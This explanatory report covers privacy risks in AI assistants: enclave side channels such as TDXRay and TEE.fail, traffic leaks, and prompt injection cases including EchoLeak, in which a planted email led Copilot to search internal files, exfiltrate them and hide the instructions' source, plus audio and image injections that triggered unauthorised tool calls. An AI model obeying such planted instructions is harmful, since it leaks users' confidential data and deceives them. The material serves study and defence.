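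The main opposition comes from civil-liberties groups. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on a phone but question whether server enclaves solve the problem. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg says the promises of confidential cloud computing have "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta.

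In a longer article for the ACLU, dkg argues that end-to-end encryption exists so that people do not have to trust the company carrying their messages. With Private Processing, they have to trust that company again, in a more complicated way. Meta owns the servers, so it has the physical access that some attacks on enclaves require, and a government could pressure Meta or the chip makers. Users also depend on outsiders to examine the software, but Meta had promised researchers only the finished programs and the source code of certain parts. To compare attestations with the public log, a user has to request a report, which few people are likely to do.

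Trail of Bits' findings support part of this argument. The attacker in its first lesson is an insider at Meta, and its concern about rebuilding the software resembles dkg's. But the audit also found the flaws before launch and led Meta to fix the serious ones, as outside review should. Trail of Bits concluded that enclaves can make private AI features possible if developers are rigorous about details.

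The two sides disagree partly because they consider different adversaries and compare enclaves with different alternatives. A well-built enclave protects messages from a dishonest employee much better than an ordinary server does. But it offers weaker protection than phone-to-phone encryption against Meta as a whole, or a government that compels it, because Meta never has the key to that encryption. A small model on the phone could avoid the problem altogether for short summaries. dkg acknowledges that this would make the app larger and would work best on expensive phones, so many WhatsApp users might not benefit.

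Consent is a separate problem, because one person in a group can ask for a summary of 50 messages that other people wrote. WhatsApp's "Advanced Chat Privacy" setting stops everyone in a chat from using that chat's messages for AI features. dkg takes the setting as an implicit admission that those features leak data, but it could equally be for people who don't want AI in their conversations, however secure it is. Either way, the members of a chat have to know about the setting to benefit from it. EFF wants an accessible way to disable AI access, and says AI built into a device's operating system should never read encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in.

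That kind of AI can bypass a messaging app's protections because it may read a message after the phone has decrypted it. In November 2026, the encrypted messaging app Signal released an update to curb access by AI agents on iPhones and Android phones. *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026) calls the update a useful new barrier and notes that it is on by default.

### What a provider can no longer detect

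A company that cannot read conversations also finds it harder to notice abuse. The operator of an ordinary AI service can search for users who are trying to plan a crime, ask staff to review suspicious cases and close the accounts responsible. A member of a WhatsApp group who receives an abusive message can report it, but in a private chat with a model, the only person who could report misuse may be the one responsible for it.

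MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* suggests that a company may be able to prevent misuse without collecting and reading chats, because the protected system could force every request through automatic safety filters. Google already does something similar. Anderson and colleagues describe safety modules that run in enclaves and check the model's answers against Google's policies before the answers reach the phone.

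Automatic filters work less well without people to review their decisions. Suppose one request in 10,000 is abusive, and a filter catches 95 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of harmless requests. The share of flagged requests that are really abusive is

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9 percent.

More than 99 of every 100 flagged requests would be harmless. Staff at an ordinary service could examine the flagged conversations and act only where justified, but no one can review the decisions of a filter inside an enclave. A strict filter will therefore refuse many innocent questions, including some from people who need help with abuse they have suffered. Making it more lenient would reduce these refusals but let more harmful requests succeed.

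Anonymity also makes repeated misuse harder to detect. Google can use tokens to limit how many requests a phone makes, but the AI servers should not be able to link 20 rephrasings of a forbidden question to the same person. A service that keeps no record of earlier requests checks each attempt separately, even when the pattern would be obvious from all of them together.

Google can collect anonymous usage statistics, which might show that a kind of abuse is increasing but not who is responsible. MIRI's proposal also includes audit logs. A log that never leaves the enclave would do little to help investigators, but sending flagged conversations to staff would let the company read them. Users would then have to trust both the filter's accuracy and the company's choice of what it flags.

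## Attacks that read data from server enclaves

Apple, Google and Meta rely on server enclaves to keep people's requests secret from whoever runs the machine. Researchers have published two attacks, TDXRay and TEE.fail, that recover secrets from such enclaves. TDXRay requires control of the host's software and recovers what a user typed. TEE.fail requires physical access to a server and recovers keys, including those that prove an enclave is genuine. Neither attack depends on a programming mistake like the ones Google's engineers found in Intel TDX, so a routine update cannot remove the cause.

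### What encrypted memory still reveals

Memory encryption hides what a program stores but not which parts of memory it uses. A hostile host can learn which parts are in use because it manages the enclave's memory and shares the processor's caches (small, fast stores of recently used data) with the enclave.

A host that watches which memory an enclave uses learns little from most of a language model's work, because the calculations usually use the same memory whatever the text. The tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered fragments that a model works with, reveals more because it looks up each fragment in a table of 100,000 entries or more. If the entry for "biopsy" always has its own fixed place in memory, a host that knows the layout and detects activity there can tell that the user wrote "biopsy" without decrypting anything.

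Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out that a protected graphics chip does not help, because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor before the model starts.

### How much TDXRay recovered

The same team, from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, demonstrated the leak on three generations of Intel server processors. The attacker in *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) controls the hypervisor, as TDX's threat model assumes, but has no physical access to the hardware.

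The team first recovered 500 one-sentence questions and scored each by its similarity to the original:

*S* = 1 − *d* / *L*,

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into the other and *L* is the length of the longer text. A 40-character question with two wrong characters scores 95 percent. The team then tried 500 invented personal profiles, and counted an item as recovered only if every character was right.

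| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly, of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Questions less than 50% similar, of 500 | 26 | 14 |
| Social Security numbers recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Card number, expiry date and security code all recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

Home addresses failed to match exactly more often because they are longer, but many of the errors were trivial, such as a slash in place of the full stop after "Ave". A thief could therefore use more of the data than the exact-match figures show.

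The attack needed to observe each prompt only once, and the added delay was too short for most people to notice. But these results assume that the attacker has already located the table's entries. This took about six hours with the team's unoptimised software, and an attacker would have to repeat it whenever the service restarted. The test service was also simple. It ran a model with 1 billion parameters, without a graphics chip, and handled one prompt at a time. Prompts would probably be harder to read on a busy service that mixes many people's requests.

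### Intel's reply and the cost of a defence

Intel responded on 2 April with a security announcement, *TDXRay* (2026). The company attributed the leak to programs whose memory use depends on secret data, and said that software inside the enclave can prevent it by following Intel's guidance on side channels. Intel had already excluded side channels of this type from TDX's threat model, so developers must deal with them.

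The reply is technically fair, since a tokenizer that used memory in the same way for every text would not leak like this. But it leaves developers with a lot of work, even though a main attraction of confidential virtual machines is that existing software runs in them unchanged. Many services also use the same few open-source tokenizers. Hornetz and colleagues add that developers lack practical tools for finding or fixing such leaks. A phone can't easily check for a fix either, because a measurement identifies the tokenizer but doesn't show whether it leaks.

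The defence that Hornetz and colleagues tested, oblivious memory, makes every lookup appear the same from outside but requires extra reading and reshuffling. Lookups became 53 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds per token. Whether users would notice the delay depends on how much text they send. At 10 microseconds per token, the defence would add a millisecond to a question of 100 tokens and a second to a case file of 100,000.

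That helps to explain why two teams disagree about whether the slowdown is acceptable. Hornetz and colleagues say it is, mainly with short prompts in mind. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, call the standard version impractical. In their measurements it slowed the tokenizer about 19-fold, and users waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first word of an answer. Moving the tokenizer to the graphics chip made it more than 600 times slower.

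Lee and colleagues designed a faster version. Because a tokenizer's tables never change, the server can keep several shuffled copies of them and reshuffle one while the others are in use. The graphics chip also starts processing the first part of a long prompt while the tokenizer handles the rest. On a TDX server with an Nvidia H100, this design matched the speed of an unprotected tokenizer for prompts of realistic size on three of the four models tested. The host can still learn a prompt's length.

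Protecting the tokenizer closes only one leak, and a change made purely for speed can undo a protection that worked before. Some servers save time by skipping the parts of a model that a given word does not activate, so the memory they use depends on the text. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) recovered both prompts and answers from a TDX enclave that used this shortcut, scoring above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences on which 1 is a perfect match. Their attack applies only to servers that take the shortcut, and it assumes that the host has a copy of the underlying model, which is realistic for open-weight models.

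Hornetz and colleagues also suggest changes to TDX itself. Intel could let customers switch off memory-management functions they don't need, much as Google's reviewers recommended for other unused features. A complete fix would require new hardware. Until then, a monitoring program inside the enclave could check for the unusual activity the attack causes.

### What TEE.fail recovered

In *TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked the hardware instead. They built their equipment for under $1,000, partly from second-hand parts. Earlier researchers had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. An attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Estimates of how long the work then takes range from three to 15 minutes.

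Two similar attacks from the previous month, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on newer servers, including those with Intel TDX and the latest version of AMD's SEV. The team extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine that passed every official check. They also extracted a private signing key from a program in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server, even with AMD's newest protection turned on. An attacker can therefore steal a program's own secrets without targeting attestation.

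The weakness comes from a tradeoff in the design of server chips. Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers used stronger encryption but covered at most 512 MB of memory. The server version covers up to a terabyte by using a faster method, in which the same data at the same memory address always has the same encrypted form. Intel told the researchers that no update can change this on existing processors, so the researchers expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

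### Why a stolen attestation key harms people far away

A stolen attestation key can do much wider damage than a stolen key that protects one server's data, because phones rely on it to identify trusted servers. The data key is useful only to someone who can reach that server's data.

In the earlier example of a photographed letter, the phone sends the photo only after checking a signed report from the server. Someone with a stolen key can forge such a report for an ordinary computer with no enclave, and it will pass every check.

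| The phone's check | Why the forged report passes |
|---|---|
| The signature leads back to the chip's maker | The stolen key is genuine |
| The measurement is in the public log | The thief copies a published measurement |
| The firmware is current | The key came from an up-to-date machine |
| The random number is the phone's own | The thief signs a new report for each phone |
| The report contains the enclave's public key | The thief puts in a different public key |

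The phone then encrypts the photo in a form the thief can decrypt. The fake server could be in a different country from the machine whose key was stolen, and the victims may be people who don't use that machine. "We can read your data and even provide you with incorrect output," the researchers said, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025).

The thief still has to get the phone to connect to the fake server. A dishonest cloud host or service operator could easily do this, but an outsider would need some way to redirect the traffic. The danger is greatest in blockchain networks that let anyone add a server if it passes attestation, because these networks send users' data to strangers' machines by design. Several of the systems Chuang and colleagues tested work this way.

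The researchers also defeated the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips. Nvidia's system relies on a confidential virtual machine to verify the connection to the chip, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. With a forged Intel report, the researchers could present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own and run a chatbot's front end without protection. Checking both companies' reports is therefore not enough without proof that the two chips are in the same machine.

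### Whether enclaves should resist physical attacks

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced that it planned no mitigation for the TEE.fail attack because physical attacks are out of scope for its enclaves. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope for its products.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to protect against. The Confidential Computing Consortium's list of simple attacks that enclaves should withstand supports this view, because it includes the type used in TEE.fail.

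Chuang and colleagues trace the dispute to a mismatch between the design and use of server enclaves. The chip makers intended them for data centres where the operator keeps intruders out, but many developers adopt them so that users don't have to trust the operator.

In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at Ritual, a company whose blockchain uses enclaves, defends relying on the data centre's physical security. Google's buildings have armed guards and biometric locks, so an attack inside one would probably involve several people, any of whom might reveal it. A government that wanted the data could more quietly serve a secret order on the cloud company. The engineer also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple. Glaze considers it a mistake to try to eliminate all need to trust the host, and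 sees the technology's purpose as making forced disclosure "technically too expensive".

This aim is sensible, but more modest than Meta's promise that not even the company can access the WhatsApp messages it processes. Given the chip makers' aim, users have to trust Meta not to physically attack its own servers.

### Rejecting stolen keys and checking where a server is

The quickest response to a stolen key is to revoke it. After Chuang and colleagues built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key, Intel updated its list of revoked certificates in November 2025 so that these attestations would fail. Services must download the new list, or their software will keep accepting the fakes. Revocation also requires someone to discover which key was stolen, and a careful thief would keep its use secret.

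A second response is to verify where the server is, which ordinary attestation does not show. A cloud company can sign a statement that it hosts a particular machine. According to the engineer at Ritual, Microsoft's cloud already provided such a signature, while Google's did not for ordinary TDX machines. Flashbots, which develops one of the systems in the TEE.fail tests, now supports checking that a confidential virtual machine runs in Google Cloud.

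Intel has announced a more general scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that would let any operator, including a small hosting company, sign for the chips it controls. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes the scheme as aimed specifically at physical attacks. It is optional, and Intel had not released the necessary tools when the engineer wrote about it.

The strictest approach is to accept only chips on a list of known machines, which Apple's hardware ledger and Meta's published identities make possible. Keys stolen from unlisted servers would then be useless. The list offers little protection against a thief inside an approved data centre, because a key stolen from a listed machine would still work until someone noticed the theft.

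All of these location checks require users to place some trust in the cloud company, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary. Users still benefit, because keeping intruders with tools out of a building is easier than preventing every administrator from looking at memory. Programmers could also change their software to compensate for the weak encryption, but The Hacker News reports that this is likely to be expensive.

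### What the network reveals

Someone without access to the server can still learn something from the encrypted traffic. Most assistants send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but the user's internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can still see the size and timing of the pieces.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this was enough to identify a conversation's topic. They trained programs to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions, using traffic from 28 commercial models. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could find 5 to 20 percent of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic.

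The projection probably overstates the observer's accuracy. A program that wrongly flagged one ordinary question in 5,000 would still have about a 10 percent chance of making no mistakes on 11,716 of them. It would also flag about 200 innocent conversations in every million, far more than it would flag correctly. The tests show that the traffic reveals the topic, but not that someone could search a whole country's conversations as precisely as projected.

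McDonald and Bar Or tried adding random padding, sending several words together and inserting dummy packets. Each defence reduced the leak without eliminating it. Some providers have since adopted initial countermeasures.

Enclaves do not prevent this leak, because the answer has to leave the enclave to reach the phone. The relays that Apple, Google and WhatsApp use don't help much, because the café owner already knows which phone is connected. NCC Group observed that Google's system added no padding, which is relevant here, although McDonald and Bar Or tested ordinary assistants, not these private services.

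### What other programs can learn from a local model

Running the model on the user's own computer keeps the conversation off the network, but other programs on that computer share its processor. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a program with no special privileges could reconstruct a local model's answers. The leak resembles TDXRay's but occurs in the reverse step, when the computer looks up each number the model produces in a table to turn it back into text.

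The researchers recovered the meaning of a model's answers on a laptop and a desktop, and from OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own machines. An attacker would have to get a program onto the computer, perhaps disguised as a harmless app or a code editor add-on. The program would also have to send the model its own prompts to learn how the model's activity corresponds to words. The usual limits on reading files or using the camera would not stop it, because it reads no protected file.

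Earlier attacks of this kind needed less common conditions. *I Know What You Said* (2025) reports an average similarity of 94.8 percent for recovered answers and 82.7 percent for recovered prompts with llama.cpp, a widely used program for running local models. Weiss and colleagues make fewer assumptions about how the model is set up, but they assume a processor that runs two programs on one core at once, as many Intel chips do. Their result therefore applies to many of the Windows and Linux computers on which people run models for privacy, but it does not establish that the attack works against Perplexity's local model on a Mac.

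### Known harm, and the evidence on images and audio

All of these results come from researchers' tests, and no one appears to have reported any of these attacks being used to steal a real user's data. Hornetz and colleagues used no production systems or real people's data. In November 2025 they notified Intel and the companies that publicly rely on enclaves for private AI, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, and Flashbots wrote that the attacks had not compromised any production systems.

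The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring, because a phone that accepts a forged attestation would not raise an alarm, and the traces TDXRay leaves are visible only to someone looking for them. New leaks also keep appearing. In November 2026, Google Cloud warned customers about three side-channel flaws in AMD's fifth-generation server processors, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). Google had already blocked attacks between virtual machines and between a virtual machine and its host, and neither Google nor AMD reported any exploitation.

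There is little evidence specific to photographs or recordings. The attacks on models recovered text or topics, and none of the studies reports reconstructing a picture or a voice. TDXRay depends on lookups in a table of word fragments. Models that accept images or sound directly usually convert them by calculation, so images and sound should not leak in the same way. But many apps extract the words from a scanned letter, or transcribe speech, before passing the text to a model. Those words then go through the tokenizer as if the user had typed them. An attacker with a stolen attestation key receives whatever the phone sends, including the photo of the letter and anyone visible in it.

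## Documents leaked by an assistant that was allowed to read them

TDXRay and TEE.fail require control of a server or physical access to one. An attacker may need neither if an assistant reads messages from strangers. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. An outsider could make Copilot leak confidential documents by sending an employee one email. An enclave would not have prevented this, because Copilot had permission to read the documents.

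### What EchoLeak exposed

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes an attack that began with an innocent-looking email to an employee, containing hidden instructions for Copilot. Copilot would read the email and follow the instructions, searching internal files for sensitive data and hiding where the instructions had come from. This was the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the employee did not have to click on anything.

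Copilot could draw on emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations, according to the United Nations University. In a hospital, these might include letters about patients. The attacker did not have to get past the access controls on those files, because Copilot used the employee's access rights. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

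Nobody appears to have been harmed. Microsoft said that its customers were unaffected, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, includes an assessment by the US agency CISA that lists no exploitation. CISA made it only three days after the disclosure, so the evidence comes mainly from Microsoft, which runs the service and is best placed to check. EchoLeak was a flaw in a live product, but the only known attack was the researchers' own. Forough and colleagues cite it as evidence that such threats are "operational rather than hypothetical", which is true only of the flaw.

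Aim reported the problem in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found related problems in May and finished the repair before the disclosure in June. Customers did not have to install anything. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a fix. He said it took that long partly because Microsoft's teams had to learn about a new kind of flaw.

Researchers disclosed more Copilot flaws after the repair. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) describes one of them, SearchLeak, which was disclosed in June 2026. On 3 December, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three more zero-click attacks. The team that had found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, also found these, according to Faisal (2026) in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Microsoft fixed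 all three between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. The researchers found that abilities Copilot had gained since 2025 created new ways for data to leak.

### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

EchoLeak is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that a model treats as legitimate instructions. Microsoft (2025) calls the injection indirect when the text arrives in material that the user has asked the model to work on, such as a web page or a shared document. The application combines that material and the user's request into one piece of text for the model. The model is trained to follow instructions but cannot reliably tell whose they are.

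Ordinary software keeps its instructions in code, separate from the data it handles. An email program displays a message containing "forward this to everyone" without forwarding it. Gruss considers mixing trusted and untrusted text a basic design flaw in AI agents, and compares such an agent to a person who does everything he reads.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison identifies a "lethal trifecta" that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Removing any one would stop the theft, but each is useful. For example, an assistant that could not read email from outsiders would be little help with an inbox.

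Most attempts at prompt injection fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attempt succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent, depending on the model. Participants could see the whole conversation, which an attacker sending an email normally cannot. *INFUSE* (2026) found a higher average success rate, 19.6 percent, on a different set of tasks. The rate was 26.3 percent for GPT-5 and 8.4 percent for the smaller GPT-5-Nano, so more capable models are not necessarily safer.

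Even a low rate offers limited comfort, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each email has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, 200 independent attempts would give the attacker a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a near copy of a failed email will probably fail too, but attackers can test their wording on a model before sending anything.

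### Why attestation does not help

Suppose Copilot had run entirely inside an enclave, and the employee's computer had checked its attestation first. Let *P* be the assistant's software, *u* the user's request, *d* the private documents and *x* the stranger's email. What the assistant does is

*a* = *P*(*u*, *d*, *x*),

while the measurement that the computer checks is *m* = *H*(*P*). The measurement depends only on the software. It is the same whether the email is an invitation to lunch or an attack, and the email may arrive weeks after the check.

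Attestation would therefore have correctly confirmed that the expected software was running on genuine hardware. That software would have read the documents inside the enclave, as intended, but then sent them to the attacker. The enclave would have kept the cloud host from reading the documents, but the attack did not depend on the host.

Running the model on the user's own device would not be enough either if the assistant could still send messages or contact websites. App permissions would not have stopped the leak, because they control whether an assistant may open a file, and Copilot was allowed to.

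Attestation becomes useful once the software limits outgoing data, as AISeal's outbound rule does, because users can then verify that they are connected to the version with the limit. They still cannot tell from the measurement how well the limit works.

### Instructions hidden in a recording

Microsoft warned in 2025 that injected instructions could also arrive in images, audio and video. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this with audio in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026). In their scenario, a user gives an assistant a recording from an outside source, perhaps to transcribe a meeting or identify music. The attacker has altered the recording but cannot see or change what the user asks.

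The team tested 13 models that process audio directly and tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing the user's request to misusing the assistant's tools. The attacks succeeded 79 to 96 percent of the time on average, with user requests the team had not used to prepare the recordings. The altered recordings still sounded natural, so a user who listened to one first would probably not notice anything wrong.

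The same approach worked on commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure, which carried out actions the user had not authorised, including emailing the user's information to someone else. The team reported the problem to both companies.

The attacker needed access to the parameters of the model or of a closely related one. This protects models whose makers keep the parameters secret, but people who run a model on their own device for privacy normally use one with published parameters. The 13 models included small ones that suit personal devices, such as Google's Gemma-3n.

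Attacks through pictures do not always need such access. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) attacked three commercial models and three open-weight ones using only altered images, while the user asked an ordinary question about the picture. The commercial models, including GPT-5.5, made the attacker's chosen tool call in at least 47 percent of cases, and the open-weight models did so in more than 82 percent. The commercial models revealed private details from the conversation even more often. The researchers could refine each image over repeated tries, so these rates overstate the chance that a hostile picture works the first time.

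In the earlier example of a photographed letter, the danger would come from whoever wrote it, because asking an assistant to explain a stranger's letter gives that stranger a way to address the assistant.

### Limiting what the assistant can send

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Probabilistic defences include marking outside text so that the model can recognise it, and using a second model to detect suspicious instructions. Microsoft advises developers to assume that injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

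One deterministic method is to block the routes data can leave by, such as certain links to untrusted websites, but this guarantees protection only for routes the company has thought of. Microsoft described this defence a month after EchoLeak became public, and the ReLeak attacks still exploited three routes a year later. Another method is to require the user's approval. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. This works well for a short email that the user reads, but less well for a long attachment.

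Information-flow control is more general. Ordinary software, separate from the model, labels each piece of data with who may receive it and whether its source is trusted. The labels stay with the data as the assistant works. If an answer *y* draws on documents 1 to *n*, and *R*ᵢ is the set of people allowed to receive document *i*, then the answer may go only to people who appear in every set:

*R*(*y*) = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ.

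Suppose a hospital letter may be shared only with the patient and their doctor, while an email from a stranger may be shared with anyone. A summary of both may then be shared only with the patient and the doctor. The software blocks the model from sending the summary to the stranger, even if text in the email led the model to try. A second rule prevents untrusted text from determining the details of an important action, such as which account receives a payment.

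The privacy check has to run outside the model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) examined an earlier defence that had carefully written privacy rules but let the model decide whether each one applied. An attacker who kept the model from recognising a request as private could bypass all the rules at once. The paper's own system uses ordinary code to decide whether a rule applies, and its protection stayed stable when the researchers changed the model.

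The same approach should help with recordings and photographs, because a file can be labeled as coming from outside without a detector having to find an instruction that people cannot hear.

### What the limits cost

The two systems below stopped every attack in their tests, but they also left many ordinary tasks unfinished.

| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SPA without information-flow control | 4 of 949 | 53.0% |
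| SPA with information-flow control | 0 of 949 | 29.0% |
| APPA | 0 in every test | 64–77%, depending on the model and test conditions |

*SPA* (2026) has the assistant write a plan, which the software checks before carrying it out. The paper tests this on AgentDojo, a standard set of text-based tasks that includes banking and travel. Without the labels, only four attacks succeeded, all in banking. Adding the labels stopped those four but cut completed tasks by almost half.

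Most of the loss came from the second rule. The software rejected about 53 percent of the plans, typically because they passed information from an untrusted source to a more trusted tool. Many legitimate requests require this. Paying a bill that arrived by email, for example, means using an account number that an outsider supplied.

When a rule blocks an action, *APPA* (2026) tries to find another way to finish the task. It completed between 77 and 92 of 120 tasks with each of three models, under two sets of conditions. Some of the failures were due to flaws in the test. For example, three tasks often counted a correct answer as wrong because it lacked an exact phrase. The tests differ too much for the table to show that APPA is better than SPA, but APPA's results suggest that an assistant can still be useful under strict limits.

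Even if none of 949 independent attacks succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. The stronger argument for these systems is that their rules block a whole class of transfers, provided that the labels are right and the software applies the rules to every route by which data can leave.

### What the limits leave open

Accurate labeling is difficult because a model mixes everything it reads. If it has read ten documents, any sentence it writes might depend on any of them. The safe choice is to give the sentence all ten sets of restrictions, but these accumulate until the assistant can send almost nothing. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found that dividing the work among more agents slows this accumulation. However, more agents can also mean more connections to monitor, up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for *n* agents, which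 is 10 for 5 agents and 190 for 20.

To be useful, an assistant must sometimes release restricted data or let less trusted data influence a protected decision. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes rules for these exceptions. If a patient allows the assistant to send medical letters to their doctor, an injected instruction could still make it send the wrong letter, or more letters than the patient wanted. An employee who plants instructions in a shared document may already be a permitted recipient.

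Limits on recipients don't protect the assistant's answer either. A stranger's email could cause the assistant to give its owner a false summary of the hospital letter without any data leaving. Microsoft also warns of covert channels, in which an outsider learns something from whether the assistant uses a tool, even if the assistant sends no private text.

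## Separate permissions and access logs for photos, audio, location and files

Phone permissions control whether an app gets data at all, before labels and outbound limits restrict what an assistant may do with it. iOS and Android control access to photos, the microphone, location and files separately, which suits an app that needs only one of them, such as a voice recorder. An AI assistant may use several together, and can sometimes infer from one type of data what another permission was meant to protect. Both systems' access logs record which app used which type of data and when, but not what the app inferred from it.

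### What each permission controls

Both systems put every app in a sandbox. On an iPhone, each app has its own directory, and Apple says that a third-party app can reach other information only through services that iOS provides. Apps need the owner's permission to use these services for photos, the camera, the microphone, calendars, contacts and other personal data, and the owner can withdraw it later. Apple also says that on a phone managed by an employer, an administrator can block the camera and microphone but cannot switch on access to them.

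The narrowest way to share a photo is through a picker. The operating system displays the library, the owner taps a picture and the app receives only that picture. Android Developers Blog (2025) explains that Android's picker needs no separate permission, and that Google Play now lets apps request the whole library only when they need it, as a gallery app does. Android and iOS also offer a middle option, in which the owner gives an app a selection of pictures and can change the selection later. Android has had this option since Android 14 (Android Developers).

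As with live camera data, none of these options limits what an app does with a picture after receiving it. The picker also gives the app the whole picture, so the app could run face recognition on everyone in the frame.

The microphone permission is cruder, because no setting limits an app to the owner's voice or to a single command. Recent versions of Android let users grant access for one occasion only, but the app still receives everything the microphone picks up during that time. iOS has a separate permission for speech recognition, but it covers Apple's own recognition service, so an app with microphone access could still transcribe the sound with a different model.

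For location, the owner decides how precise the data is as well as when an app may have it. Android's approximate location used to be based on a fixed grid of squares 2 km wide. Clifford and Rulhania (2026), in *Redefining Location Privacy*, explain why Google is changing this in Android 17. If ρ people live in each square kilometre, a square with sides of *s* kilometres contains about

*n* = ρ × *s*²

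people. A 2 km square holds about 20,000 people in a city with 5,000 per square kilometre, but only four in countryside with one per square kilometre, where an "approximate" location might point to a single household. Android 17 enlarges the area where fewer people live. To include 1,000 people in that countryside, a square would need sides of about 32 km. Clifford and Rulhania do not give the number Google aims for.

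Android 17 also adds a button that gives an app the user's precise location for one session, which is enough to find a nearby shop. Continuous access can reveal much more, even at low precision, including when the user is out of town or whether they spend some nights in a different area.

Files work much like photos. The app opens a system window and receives the document that the owner chooses. The permission doesn't depend on the document's contents, so it is the same for a recipe and a hospital letter. Access to iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage, is broader by default. Once the owner signs in to iCloud, apps have access to iCloud Drive unless the owner turns off their access.

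Apple acknowledges that its protections are not designed to cover "choices a user might be tricked into making". Users can also share more than they intend without being tricked, because they may not realise what else a photo or recording contains.

### How one type of data reveals another

For the 2019 paper *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues ran more than 88,000 Android apps and looked for any that sent out private data they had no permission to obtain. They showed how apps got around the permission system. The photo-printing app Shutterfly, for example, sent precise coordinates to its servers without the location permission. It could read the owner's photos, and phones often save the location where a photo was taken in its file.

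Other apps found the hardware address of the Wi-Fi router, which can reveal a street location because companies have mapped millions of routers. Some apps saved the phone's unique identifying number in shared storage, where apps without permission to access that number could read it.

Google paid the researchers a reward and addressed these problems in Android 10, released later that year. Android has since required an additional permission for reading a photo's coordinates and the location permission for reading most information about nearby Wi-Fi networks.

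Many apps get the additional permission to read photo coordinates. Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, recorded the permissions on 132 people's Android phones in spring 2022. Apps that had requested access to photo coordinates had it in 52.5 percent of cases, compared with 48.0 percent for precise location.

Android's photo picker removes coordinates by default. Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over your shared photo location data* (2026) describes a change in August that lets apps request them. The picker shows the question "Include location info?" and remembers the answer for that app. The first app to use it was the photo editor Snapseed, according to Android Authority's *This fan-favorite image editor is the first app* (2026). Remembering the answer saves time, but someone who agrees while sharing a holiday picture will also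 share the coordinates of a later picture taken at home, unless they change the setting.

A voice memo can reveal where it was recorded, even without location data, if it picks up a station announcement or a receptionist calling the next patient. A persistent cough in the recording may suggest an illness.

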